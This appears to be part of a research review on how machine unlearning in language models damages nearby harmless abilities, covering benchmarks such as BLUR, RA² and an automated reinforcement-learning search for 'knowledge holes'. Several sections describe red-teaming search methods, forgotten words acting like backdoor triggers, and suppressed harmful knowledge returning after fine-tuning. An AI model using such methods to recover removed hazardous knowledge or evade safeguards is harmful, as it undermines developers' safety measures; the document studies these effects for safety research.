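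The damage from the evaluation-aware sets depended heavily on the model. After SimNPO, Llama's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 64.6% to about 27%, and its score on grade-school math fell by 11.8 points. Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 of its 34.7 points on factual questions about the songs and books. Olmo-3-7B lost less than one point on average across the general tests.

With UNDIAL, the same sets left the average general score unchanged, yet the models lost 84% of the extractable windows in other works. A developer who looked only at the general tests would have concluded that the unlearning was clean. (The RMU averages hide an even starker contrast. With the shared-words set, RMU reduced Llama's BBH score to zero and barely affected the other two models.)

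Jha and colleagues count the loss of text from other songs and books as damage because no unlearning request covered those works, and most of the books come from Project Gutenberg, which distributes out-of-copyright books. A music company might still welcome the loss of other songs' lyrics. The retain set was general WikiText, so training did nothing specific to protect songs and books. Adding excerpts from other works to that set might have reduced the loss.

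### Private data outside the forget set

Forgetting also spreads between pieces of private information that have no obvious connection. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron. They asked it for private details with the prompt "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]", and it answered 14.5% of these questions correctly. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn a fifth of the details. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 0.49% of the targeted questions and 0.43% of the untargeted ones. Its MMLU score was 52.59% both before and after unlearning.

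The result shows that forgetting spreads, but because all of this data was private, it doesn't show a loss of harmless knowledge. The spread helps a company that can't find every private detail in its training data. The forgetting was also mostly easy to reverse. After further training on 50 examples, the model again answered about 54% of both groups of questions, compared with 61% for the original model with similar training.

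Chen and colleagues found the same spread among the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. Gradient ascent on a fifth of these facts reduced correct answers from 42% to zero for both targeted and untargeted authors. The authors are unrelated, so a link in meaning can't explain this. Similar wording might explain it, since Chang and Lee found that performance drops most on questions phrased like the forget set.

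Gradient similarity was the best predictor of which untargeted Enron details the model forgot, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Similarity of the model's activations was a weaker predictor, with correlations of up to 0.36. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of about −0.05.

### Overlapping gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss on an example fastest. Let $\ell_f$ be the loss on a forget example and $\ell_e$ the loss on some other example. A step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta \nabla \ell_f$, and for a small step the other loss changes by

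$$\Delta \ell_e \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell_f \cdot \nabla \ell_e$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the model gets worse at the other example too. If they are at right angles, the other example is unaffected. Adding a retain term with weight $\alpha$ and loss $\ell_r$ gives

$$\Delta \ell_e \approx \eta \left( \nabla \ell_f \cdot \nabla \ell_e - \alpha \, \nabla \ell_r \cdot \nabla \ell_e \right)$$

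The retain term therefore protects an example only if the retain data's gradient overlaps with that example's gradient. This could explain why general encyclopedia text kept MMLU scores stable in the WMDP experiments but did little to preserve performance on virology.

For one very small step, the formula follows from calculus. The correlation of 0.73 in *PrivUn* is informative because it comes from a whole unlearning run, during which the gradients change. Gradient similarity at the start still accounted for about half of the variation in forgetting ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$), though for less than a third with NPO.

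In *RepSelect* (2026), unlearning a fact about one capital city carried over to a fact about another capital at 84% strength, but to facts such as "water contains hydrogen" at only 7% to 10%. Translations of the original fact better separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, because they keep the meaning and change the words. The effect was about 50% for German and Spanish, which have words similar to the English ones, and weak for Russian and Portuguese. These are a few hand-picked sentences, but they suggest that much of the effect comes from shared words.

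An older experiment fits the same account. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, taught models invented sales and employment contracts, then removed one contract and tested others that shared no company or person with it. When they used gradient ascent to remove a sales contract from Llama-2-7B, the model scored 0.77 out of 1 on an unconnected sales contract and 0.96 on an unconnected employment contract. Removing an employment contract reversed the pattern, with scores of 0.95 on sales and 0.74 on employment. Each type of contract had its own template, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from that of wording.

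A forget set can be especially harmful when it includes data the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) mixed such data into a removal request and tracked how much the gradients overlapped with those from the retain set during gradient ascent. Gradients from memorised facts overlapped little, while those from unfamiliar data overlapped much more and caused most of the damage. According to the paper, the model has no specific memory of unfamiliar data to suppress, so the updates fall on weights it uses for many other things. If this holds generally, a developer who widens a forget set to be safe may mainly cause more damage.

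### Shared representations

The other explanation is that the model uses some of the same internal features for forgotten and retained material. If it uses the same features to process influenza and a dangerous virus, disrupting them for one will disrupt them for the other. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the model's answers to retained examples changed more after unlearning when the activations for those examples were closer to those for the forget set. The paper measured this change by word overlap between the old and new answers. The result is a correlation, and other kinds of similarity could explain it.

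The two explanations are closely connected. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a single token, the gradient for the weights is $\delta h^\top$, so the overlap between a forget example and another example at this layer is

$$(h_f \cdot h_e)\,(\delta_f \cdot \delta_e)$$

When two examples have similar activations, the first factor is large. The overlap can still be small, because the second factor is close to zero if the examples need different changes to the layer's output. This may be why, in *PrivUn*, activations predicted forgetting less well than gradients did.

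The best evidence for shared representations comes from an experiment that changed them directly. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text. They set aside a few units in each layer for biology (1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units). Biology articles could update only those units for a share of the training steps, which ranged from none in the first model to all in the sixth. The larger this share was, the more the model's activations on biology text differed from those on other text.

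The researchers then removed biology from all six models with the same data and methods, and compared the damage at an equal level of forgetting. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the models with the most separate representations suffered about a quarter as much damage on retained text as the ordinary model. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on retain data, the difference was only 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped.

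Unlearning damaged performance more on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science than on the retained text. These subjects are close to biology, and the retain term did not cover them. Separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with weighted gradient ascent, but with RMU the damage was too small to show a clear order.

Since the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training could have changed more than how much the representations overlap. Their models are also small, with 254 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the Llama models used in the other experiments.

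## Harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject

The retention tests described so far present each harmless question on its own. In real prompts, a harmless question may come right after a sentence, a citation or another question from the forgotten subject. *RA²* (October 2026) tested a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, which correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green. When the researchers put a note before the question saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity risk review, the same model wrote "This is a saaaa". The model still had the knowledge but could no longer use it in that setting, and a test that presented the question alone would have missed the problem.

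### Two questions in one prompt

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. To see what this separation misses, the study used prompts that each joined a TOFU question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. The prompts imitate those of an ordinary user who isn't trying to trick the model.

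In the paper's example, the retrained reference gave a made-up answer about the forgotten author and named the retained one correctly, which is the ideal result. A model trained to favor refusals replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then corrupts the model's input. The classifier missed this one, so the model answered both questions correctly. Over the whole test, refusal training and ECO both did well on retain questions alone but much worse on the same questions in pairs, mostly because the models refused the entire prompt. Gradient ascent was about as accurate on pairs as on retain questions alone, but it was less accurate than the other two methods on the questions alone.

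Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, reduced this kind of test to one number. They ask a forget question and a retain question together, in both orders, and score each answer from 0 to 1. The score averages word overlap with the correct answer, similarity to the original model's answer, and another model's grade. Then

$$\text{separability} = \max(\text{average retain score} - \text{average forget score},\ 0)$$

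A perfect method has a separability of 1, and a method that treats both questions alike has a separability of 0. On the task of forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors, one method trained the model to make uniformly random predictions on the forget set. With one question per prompt, it scored 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting, but its separability was only 0.04. The best of the ten existing methods reached a separability of 0.28.

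Jeung and colleagues found that the failure depends on the type of method. If a method only suppresses the correct answer, a forget question anywhere in the prompt lowers the score on the retain question to about the level of the forget questions. Models trained to refuse have trouble with any pair of questions. They often refuse the second of two harmless questions, and they reveal more about a forgotten author when a second forget question follows. The low separability therefore comes partly from the unfamiliar format rather than the forgotten subject. The paper's remedy, training on mixed prompts, worked with up to eight questions at once, though the test prompts then resemble the training prompts.

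### Methods that fit the test questions

Thaker and colleagues also argue that current benchmarks encourage researchers to design methods around the test questions. To demonstrate this on TOFU, they wrote a filter that refuses whenever the question or the model's answer contains a forgotten author's full name. On the largest task, it refused 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. It missed one question-and-answer pair that gave only a surname. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, and on a joined prompt it would also discard the correct answer about the retained author.

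Their other example is ECO's classifier for WMDP, which its developers trained on benchmark questions instead of the supplied forget texts. The testing program begins each prompt with a line naming the subject. The names of the harmless subjects generally included "college", while those of the hazardous ones did not. The classifier sorted the questions perfectly by relying on that word. Without the opening line, its accuracy was 37%, worse than a coin toss.

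Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold back some questions, including some in formats that developers have not seen. They doubt that better benchmarks alone will solve the problem, because a method that passes one modified test may still fail the next.

### How BLUR tests overlap

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these modifications into a benchmark called BLUR, which covers TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and Harry Potter trivia. For WMDP, they rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones and paired each with a random retain question from a set of 713 on seven college subjects. The score measures what share of the original model's answer to the retain question reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's output. The table also includes two WMDP results from *RA²*, one for RMU and one for the original model.

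| Model | TOFU: retain question alone | TOFU: joined | WMDP: retain question alone | WMDP: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| NPO + KL | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| RMU | – | – | 0.56 | 0.13 |

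On TOFU, every method except gradient ascent lost at least a third of its score when the questions were joined. Scores fell further on WMDP, but the original model's score also fell there, from 1.00 to 0.24. The 1.00 on single questions is automatic, because the test compares the original model's answer with itself. Gradient ascent keeps 23% of the original model's score on single questions and 24% on joined ones, and RMU keeps 56% and 54%. This comparison is imperfect, since even a harmless change of wording would lower the single-question scores. Still, most of the apparent WMDP damage seems to come from the joined format, although NPO with a KL term does lose more on joined questions (20% against 14%). The TOFU columns have no original-model score for the same comparison.

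BLUR also includes 50 questions whose two halves can't be separated, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. After unlearning Harry Potter, the models' answers scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings* in more than 80% of cases. (Llama-2-7B was not strong here to begin with. Its original answer stated that the Ring is not a physical object.)

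### One word from the forgotten subject

An even smaller change can disrupt an unlearned model. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's biology texts. The right answer stayed the same, and an absurd option should, if anything, make a question easier. On college biology, accuracy fell by 2% for the original Zephyr and by 20% for the RMU version.

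Three later studies repeated the test on Zephyr, including *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). BLUR's version inserts a term chosen at random from a list of forget-set keywords. The table shows the change in overall MMLU, in points.

| Study | Original model | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Thaker and colleagues | −12 | −27 |
| Hu, Kale and colleagues | – | −11.3 |
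| Dang and colleagues | +1.4 | −9.5 |
| *RA²* | +3.0 | −3.9 |

All four studies found that RMU made the model more fragile, but the size of the effect varies widely. The largest estimate comes from the only study in which the original model lost accuracy too, so something else about its prompts may have made the questions harder.

The results for NPO conflict. With a KL term, NPO's score fell from 55.8% to 29.4% in the experiments by Dang and colleagues, but rose from 57.6% to 59.5% in BLUR. Hu, Kale and colleagues suggest that methods like NPO make forgotten terms so improbable that the model can more easily rule out the inserted option. That can't explain the drop Dang and colleagues found, so the details of training probably matter as much as which method is used.

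### How the disturbance reaches the answer

The likely cause in RMU is its loss, which pushes the activations on forget text toward a fixed random vector. The forget texts are whole papers, so training affects the subject's ordinary words as well as the dangerous content. When one of these words appears in a harmless question, the altered layers produce disturbed activations for it. Later tokens draw on these activations, so the disturbance reaches the last token, where the model chooses its answer. The retain term does little to prevent this if its encyclopedia text rarely contains such words.

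Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. Here nobody intends it, but the forgotten words act as triggers. If such a word changes the activations $z$ of a harmless prompt by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the output changes by roughly

$$\Delta \approx J\varepsilon$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. They treat $\varepsilon$ as random noise with an average of zero, which is an odd fit for RMU, since its loss pushes every forget token toward the same vector. But one prediction doesn't depend on that assumption: a longer target vector should do more harm. In their experiments, accuracy on the altered MMLU questions did tend to fall as they lengthened the vector.

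As a remedy, they add a little random noise to the activations that the retain term trains the model to match, so that the model learns to tolerate disturbance. This raised RMU's accuracy on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3%, and that of a variant called Adaptive RMU from 43.3% to 56.6%. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points for both methods. But models trained this way regained the hazardous knowledge faster when the researchers retrained them on forget texts.

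### Forget-adjacent utility

*RA²* gives the ability at stake a name, *forget-adjacent utility*, and a formal definition. Let $x$ be a harmless question with answer $y$, and let $s(f, x, y)$ be model $f$'s score on it. Let $T(x; c)$ be the same question with some context $c$ from the forgotten subject added. Then

$$U_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\,[s(f, x, y)] \qquad U_{\text{adj}} = \mathbb{E}\,[s(f, T(x; c), y)] \qquad \Delta_{\text{adj}} = U_{\text{clean}} - U_{\text{adj}}$$

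The added context must leave the question unchanged, and the answer must neither reveal the forgotten knowledge nor help anyone infer it. A large $\Delta_{\text{adj}}$ means the model can answer the question but fails when the added context mentions the forgotten subject.

The paper uses three tests. The first is the swapped MMLU option. The second puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question and scores only the MMLU answer. In one example, a question about detecting biological attacks comes before one on abstract algebra. The third puts the label "biosecurity risk" before a harmless question, such as one about accounting. Scores on this third test in the single-run tables are multiples of 1/64, so it probably has only 64 questions, and small differences on it mean little.

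The paper also proposes an unlearning method, likewise called RA². Instead of using a random target like RMU's, it sends the activations on forget text toward activations that the model normally produces on retain text. It stores 5,000 of these as anchors $r_j$ and, for each forget token $t$ on Zephyr, finds the three nearest. The forget term is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \sum_j \alpha_j \left(1 - \cos(h_\theta(t), r_j)\right)$$

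where $h_\theta(t)$ is the token's activation and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, with more weight on closer anchors. The retain term is like RMU's, but applies one layer higher. The aim is for later layers to receive something they can still process.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT is RMU with added adversarial training, which makes the forgetting harder to undo.

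| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU, option swapped | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| + RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| + RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| + RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| + RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| + RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| + RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

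On Zephyr, RMU and RMU-LAT keep nearly all of the original MMLU score, but after one WMDP question they do little or no better than guessing. RA² does much better, but its accuracy falls from 56.6% to 42.2%, a drop of 14.4 points compared with 2.2 for the original model. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it can no longer answer nearly half of the questions that it could answer from knowledge in a clean prompt. On Qwen, RA² has the best score after a WMDP question because it keeps more general ability in clean prompts, although its drop of 16.0 points is larger than RMU's 12.8.

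This comparison omits plain NPO, which the paper tested in a separate experiment. There, NPO scored 45.3% after a WMDP question, higher than RA², with similar forgetting (29.9% on WMDP) and 54.2% on clean MMLU. This result fits poorly with the paper's explanation that the problem comes from methods that push activations away without giving them a target, because the paper counts NPO among those methods. Combining NPO with the anchors raised these scores to 49.1% after a WMDP question and 57.3% on clean MMLU.

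### What a stable clean score can hide

*RA²* also tested a forget term with its sign reversed, so that it pushed activations away from the anchors with the same strength. The two models forgot about equally well, scoring 30.6% on WMDP with attraction and 29.3% with repulsion. Clean MMLU was slightly higher with repulsion, at 57.2% against 56.8%. But on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, the repelled model scored only 25.9%, against 44.6% for the attracted one. Choosing between them by forgetting and clean MMLU alone would have favored the repelled model. Across twelve directions of push, clean MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%, while accuracy after a WMDP question ranged from 23.5% to 44.6%.

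In the experiment with smaller retain sets, 25 Wikitext passages preserved clean MMLU scores about as well as 500 did. This also suggests that a stable clean score is weak evidence that the retain data protected a wide range of knowledge.

After a WMDP question, the model trained with 25 passages scored 51.8%, ten points more than the one trained with 500. The smaller retain sets may have produced less forgetting, so this result doesn't show that less retain data is better. The paper gives no forgetting scores for these runs, and clean MMLU scores can't show how much the models forgot. In the paper's other experiments, weaker forgetting led to less disruption. With the forget term at about two thirds of its usual strength, for example, the model scored 53.9% after a WMDP question but still answered 49.7% of WMDP correctly.

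### When suppression is wanted

Some loss of ability near hazardous material may be welcome. If someone asks how to make a virus more transmissible and then asks a general laboratory question, both questions may serve the same project, and a developer could reasonably want the model to become less helpful. It can also be unclear how a model should respond to a single question. Hu, Kale and colleagues give the example of the question of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The treatment is harmless, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also serve as a bioweapon.

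This argument applies to only a small part of the measured loss. Virology, computer security and college biology make up about 3% of MMLU. If the test after a WMDP question has the same mix of subjects, losing all knowledge of those three would lower the score by about one point, but RA² lost 14.4. Most of the rest comes from subjects like algebra and accounting, where wrong answers have no safety benefit.

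Accidental disruption is also a poor safeguard. A malicious user can get around it by asking the harmless question in a new conversation. An honest user gets gibberish or a wrong answer with no explanation, whereas a deliberate refusal would at least tell them what had happened. Forgetting also does not seem to require the disruption. *RA²* tested the reverse order, with a harmless MMLU question before a WMDP biology question. RA² scored 29.6% on the hazardous question, almost the same as the 29.3% it scored without the MMLU question.

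Forget-adjacent utility excludes answers that would help someone recover the forgotten knowledge. But people may disagree about which answers would do so, for instance when a virology question comes right after one about bioweapons.

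## Searching for lost abilities that fixed tests miss

The tests described so far use questions that someone chose in advance, so they can find only the losses that someone thought to look for. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead trained a second language model to hunt for harmless questions that an unlearned model answers badly. They call a question a *knowledge hole* if it has four properties:

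1. It is a valid, understandable question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. Nothing in the forget set would help answer it.

The last property excludes knowledge that the model was supposed to lose.

Ko and colleagues looked for holes in models' abilities after unlearning with four methods. They applied three of the methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct: LLMU, gradient ascent with a KL term, and NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. The forget set was 50 harmful questions and answers on topics such as drug abuse and weapons, and the retain set was the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They trained each model until its *harm score* reached zero. This score is the share of the model's answers to the forget-set questions that another model flags as harmful. For the fourth method, RMU, they used a Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released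 after removing hazardous biology knowledge.

### Adjacent questions from keywords

To test adjacent knowledge, Ko and colleagues had a language model pick out key terms from each forget text and write a harmless question about each one. In the example they gave the model, instructions for a pipe bomb lead to questions about how plumbers use pipes and how farmers use potassium nitrate. This method produced 200 questions from 50 harmful samples (four per sample) and 1,000 from 200 biology papers (five per paper).

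GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that a forget text could help answer. This left 161 questions for the first three methods but only 105 for RMU, because the biology papers contain so much ordinary science that the filter discarded many harmless questions. The filter also checked questions against only those 200 papers, while Li and colleagues wanted to remove expert virology in general, so some of the remaining questions may test knowledge they meant to remove.

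### A search rewarded for failure

The search for other failures uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. The search model, Llama-2-7B, reads a seed question and writes a new question $q$. The unlearned model gives an answer $r$, and GPT-4o mini scores the pair. Training then makes the search model more likely to write questions like those that earned a high reward. The seeds are the keyword questions plus others drawn from the retain data. For a given seed, the reward is

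$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[J(q,r) + \lambda_{\text{ng}} N_{\text{ng}}(q) + \lambda_{\text{s}} N_{\text{s}}(q)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_{\text{en}} H(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the search model's probability distribution over questions and the constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

- $J(q,r)$ rewards failure. It is 10 if the question is valid and the answer is gibberish, and 0 if the question is invalid. Other answers to valid questions get 0 to 9, with more for worse answers.
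- $N_{\text{ng}}(q)$ rewards new wording. It falls when the question shares short word sequences with earlier questions.
- $N_{\text{s}}(q)$ rewards new meaning. It falls when the question's embedding is close to those of earlier questions.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a penalty for moving far from a reference language model, which keeps the questions in natural language.
- $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the search model's output, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many questions.

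The last four terms come from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), which searched for prompts that make a model write toxic text. It found that a search rewarded mainly for success soon settles on a few prompts that work and repeats them. Rewarding entropy alone doesn't solve this, since a model can choose at random among questions it has already tried. The novelty terms help more because they lower a question's reward each time a similar one appears.

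Ko and colleagues kept every question that earned the maximum $J$ of 10 during training, which gave 1,334 to 1,938 questions per method. They filtered these as before, removed near-duplicates, and cut each set until it was about as varied as the adjacent questions. The final sets had 75 questions for RMU and 300 to 350 for each other method.

### Results for the four methods

GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually means the answer is incomplete or gibberish.

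| Method | Adjacent questions: before → after | Lowest score after | Searched questions: before → after | Lowest score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4% |
| NPO + retain training | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3% |
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7% |

The same models' scores on general tests changed much less. All are percentages except MT-Bench, and ARC-easy is a test of school science.

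| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | ARC-easy | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 56.0 → 60.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 56.0 → 58.1 |
| NPO + retain training | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 56.0 → 57.5 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 55.3 → 55.3 |

The contrast is clearest for RMU, whose general scores barely moved even though it got the lowest possible score on 48 of the 105 adjacent questions. The averages imply that its other 57 answers scored about 7.4, almost as high as the original model's. RMU therefore seems to either leave an answer nearly intact or destroy it completely.

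The contrast is weaker for LLMU and gradient ascent. After unlearning with LLMU, the model lost almost a quarter of its MT-Bench score and over 10 points on ARC-easy. Ko and colleagues call the changes on general tests modest, but a developer who ran these two tests would have noticed something wrong.

Most of the published failures are broken text rather than wrong facts. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the gradient ascent model repeated the word "here". The NPO model began a sensible sentence about catching butterflies, then got stuck on "1. P". LLMU's answers were often readable but irrelevant. For example, it answered a question about losing weight with a reply about freedom and Cuban sugarcane.

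LLMU's training may explain this. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) introduced the method, which trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to harmful prompts. Yao, Xu and Liu count nonsense replies to such prompts as success because they assume no examples of good replies are available. In the searched questions, the same behaviour has spread to harmless prompts.

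The term "knowledge hole" therefore slightly overstates what the experiment shows. A model stuck on "1. P" gives the user no answer, but it may still contain the knowledge of how to catch a butterfly. Ko and colleagues did not test whether it could pick the right answer from a list. If the knowledge survives, that would help explain why scores on MMLU, which requires only one letter per question, hardly changed.

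The search was meant to find questions on topics unrelated to the forget set. For the three methods applied to Mistral, it found questions about food, folklore, entertainment and education. For RMU, nearly all the topics were viruses, vaccines and laboratory methods, even though at least half of the available seed material came from general Wikipedia text or neighbouring biology. This fits the earlier finding that RMU does most of its damage near the target.

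### Why TruthfulQA scores rose

TruthfulQA was the only test on which all three Mistral models improved, by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Ko and colleagues think this is probably because these models trained on it as their retain set. RMU, which used Wikitext instead, scored the same before and after unlearning.

The rise is misleading as a retention score. LLMU scores best of the three on TruthfulQA and NPO scores worst, but the order is reversed on MMLU, MT-Bench and ARC-easy. Choosing by TruthfulQA alone would favor LLMU, the most damaged of the three on every other general test.

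Using TruthfulQA both as retain data and to measure utility goes back to the LLMU paper. Yao and colleagues found that a retain set works better if it has the same format as the forget set, because otherwise the model can learn to decide from the format alone whether to answer properly. Their harmful data was in question-and-answer format, so they chose TruthfulQA as the retain set. They then measured utility by having a reward model grade answers to TruthfulQA questions. On two of their three models, the full method scored higher than the original model. They attributed this to random sampling, but training on TruthfulQA could also explain it.

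### What 98.7% means

The figure for RMU is 74 of 75 questions. Ko and colleagues selected those questions because the model had already failed on similar ones during the search, so a successful search should produce a rate near 100%. The result shows that such failures exist and that an automated search can find many of them. It does not measure how often a user would encounter one, which would require a sample of the questions users ask.

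Selecting test questions has a similar effect outside unlearning. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took a language test on which most models scored 80% to 90% and removed the questions that were easy for one strong model. No model scored above 45% on the remaining questions. Scores also fell more for the model used to select the questions, and for models built on it, than for the others.

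Ko and colleagues saved the LLMU model at three points during unlearning and ran the search on each. The searched score depended little on the amount of damage.

| Training step | Harm score | Adjacent questions | Searched questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.54 | 7.16 | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 7.01 | 1.27 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0.00 | 3.45 | 1.13 | 5.08 |

At step 600, the model answered adjacent questions almost as well as the original (7.26), yet the search found questions on which it averaged 1.27. By step 740, the adjacent score had halved, but the searched score was already too low to fall much further. Ko and colleagues take this as evidence that any unlearning creates holes. It also means that a low searched score can't show whether a model is slightly or badly damaged.

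The same table suggests that the stopping rule caused much of the damage. A harm score of 0.04 is two harmful answers out of 50. Eliminating those last two also removed half of the adjacent quality and caused most of the MT-Bench loss, so a developer who could tolerate two harmful answers would have had a much better model.

Ko and colleagues don't report running the search against the original model, which would help put these results in context because ordinary models also fail on some valid questions. The reward also doesn't depend on the original model's answers, so the search doesn't favor questions that the original answers well. The original Mistral scored only about 6 on the searched questions, compared with 7.26 on the adjacent ones. Some of the searched questions are odd for any chatbot, such as what makes it feel most alive. Rewarding the difference between the original and unlearned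 models' answers would target lost abilities more directly.

The adjacent results are better evidence of how common the damage is, because the questions did not depend on what the unlearned model could answer. Between 32% and 75% of these questions got the lowest score. These rates apply only to questions about terms from the forget texts. With 105 questions, RMU's 45.7% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

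### Reliance on model judges

GPT-4o mini scored answers during the search, filtered the questions and graded the final answers. A quirk in its grading could have shaped the test set and then raised the failure rate on it. To check this, Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU, this time training all the weights instead of a small add-on. They trained three models from different random seeds, had each answer the questions three times, and added GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini as judges.

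The judges agreed closely. After unlearning, the average score on searched questions fell from 6.25–6.51 to 2.36–2.51, depending on the judge, and the average on adjacent questions fell from 7.33–7.95 to 5.24–5.78. The MT-Bench score hardly changed, going from 6.70 to 6.62, so these models are a clearer example than the original LLMU run of lost abilities that a fixed test misses.

The adjacent result is less certain than it looks. Ko and colleagues report a statistically significant drop ($p \approx 0.016$), with scores varying by about 2 points between runs. That p-value matches a test that treats nine results as independent, but they come from only three trained models. With three independent results and the same spread, $p$ would be about 0.2. The drop on searched questions was much more consistent.

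Agreement among judges also doesn't show that people would agree with them, especially since all three come from OpenAI. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small open models had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with human raters, though they agreed more with each other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that raw agreement overstated their accuracy by 33 to 41 points compared with a measure that corrects for chance.

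These problems matter most for fine distinctions, such as whether an answer deserves a 5 or a 7, and less for answers that endlessly repeat "here", which any reasonable judge would mark down. The share of answers with the lowest score is therefore more trustworthy than small differences in average scores.

### Two attempts at repair

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by fine-tuning it on the adjacent and searched questions they had found. One version used ordinary training, and the other used a KL term to pull the model's predictions back toward those of the original model. They then searched the repaired models again.

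| Repair | Harm score | Adjacent questions | Searched questions used in repair | Newly searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 3.45 | – | 1.13 |
| Ordinary training | 0.10 | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| KL term | 0.90 | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Both repairs restored the models' ability to answer the adjacent questions, as expected, since the models trained on them. But after ordinary training, 10% of the answers to forget-set questions were harmful again, and after training with the KL term, 90% were. The repair data had been filtered to exclude questions that overlapped with the forget set, so the harmful knowledge had probably survived unlearning in a suppressed form.

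The search also found new failures in both models. After ordinary training, 65.5% of the new questions got the lowest score, compared with 15.0% after the KL repair. The KL-repaired model has a harm score of 0.90, which means it has lost most of its unlearning, so searching it is the closest the paper comes to searching the original model. The search still lowered this model's average score to 2.25, so some of the failures may be weaknesses that the original model already had.

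In the other attempt, Ko and colleagues put the discovered questions into the retain set. After the first search, the new set had 600 searched questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA, which kept the total at 817. They unlearned again with this set until the harm score reached zero, searched the new model, and repeated the process for three rounds.

| Round | Adjacent questions | Lowest score | Newly searched questions | Lowest score |
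|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.45 | 38.5% | 1.13 | 89.4% |
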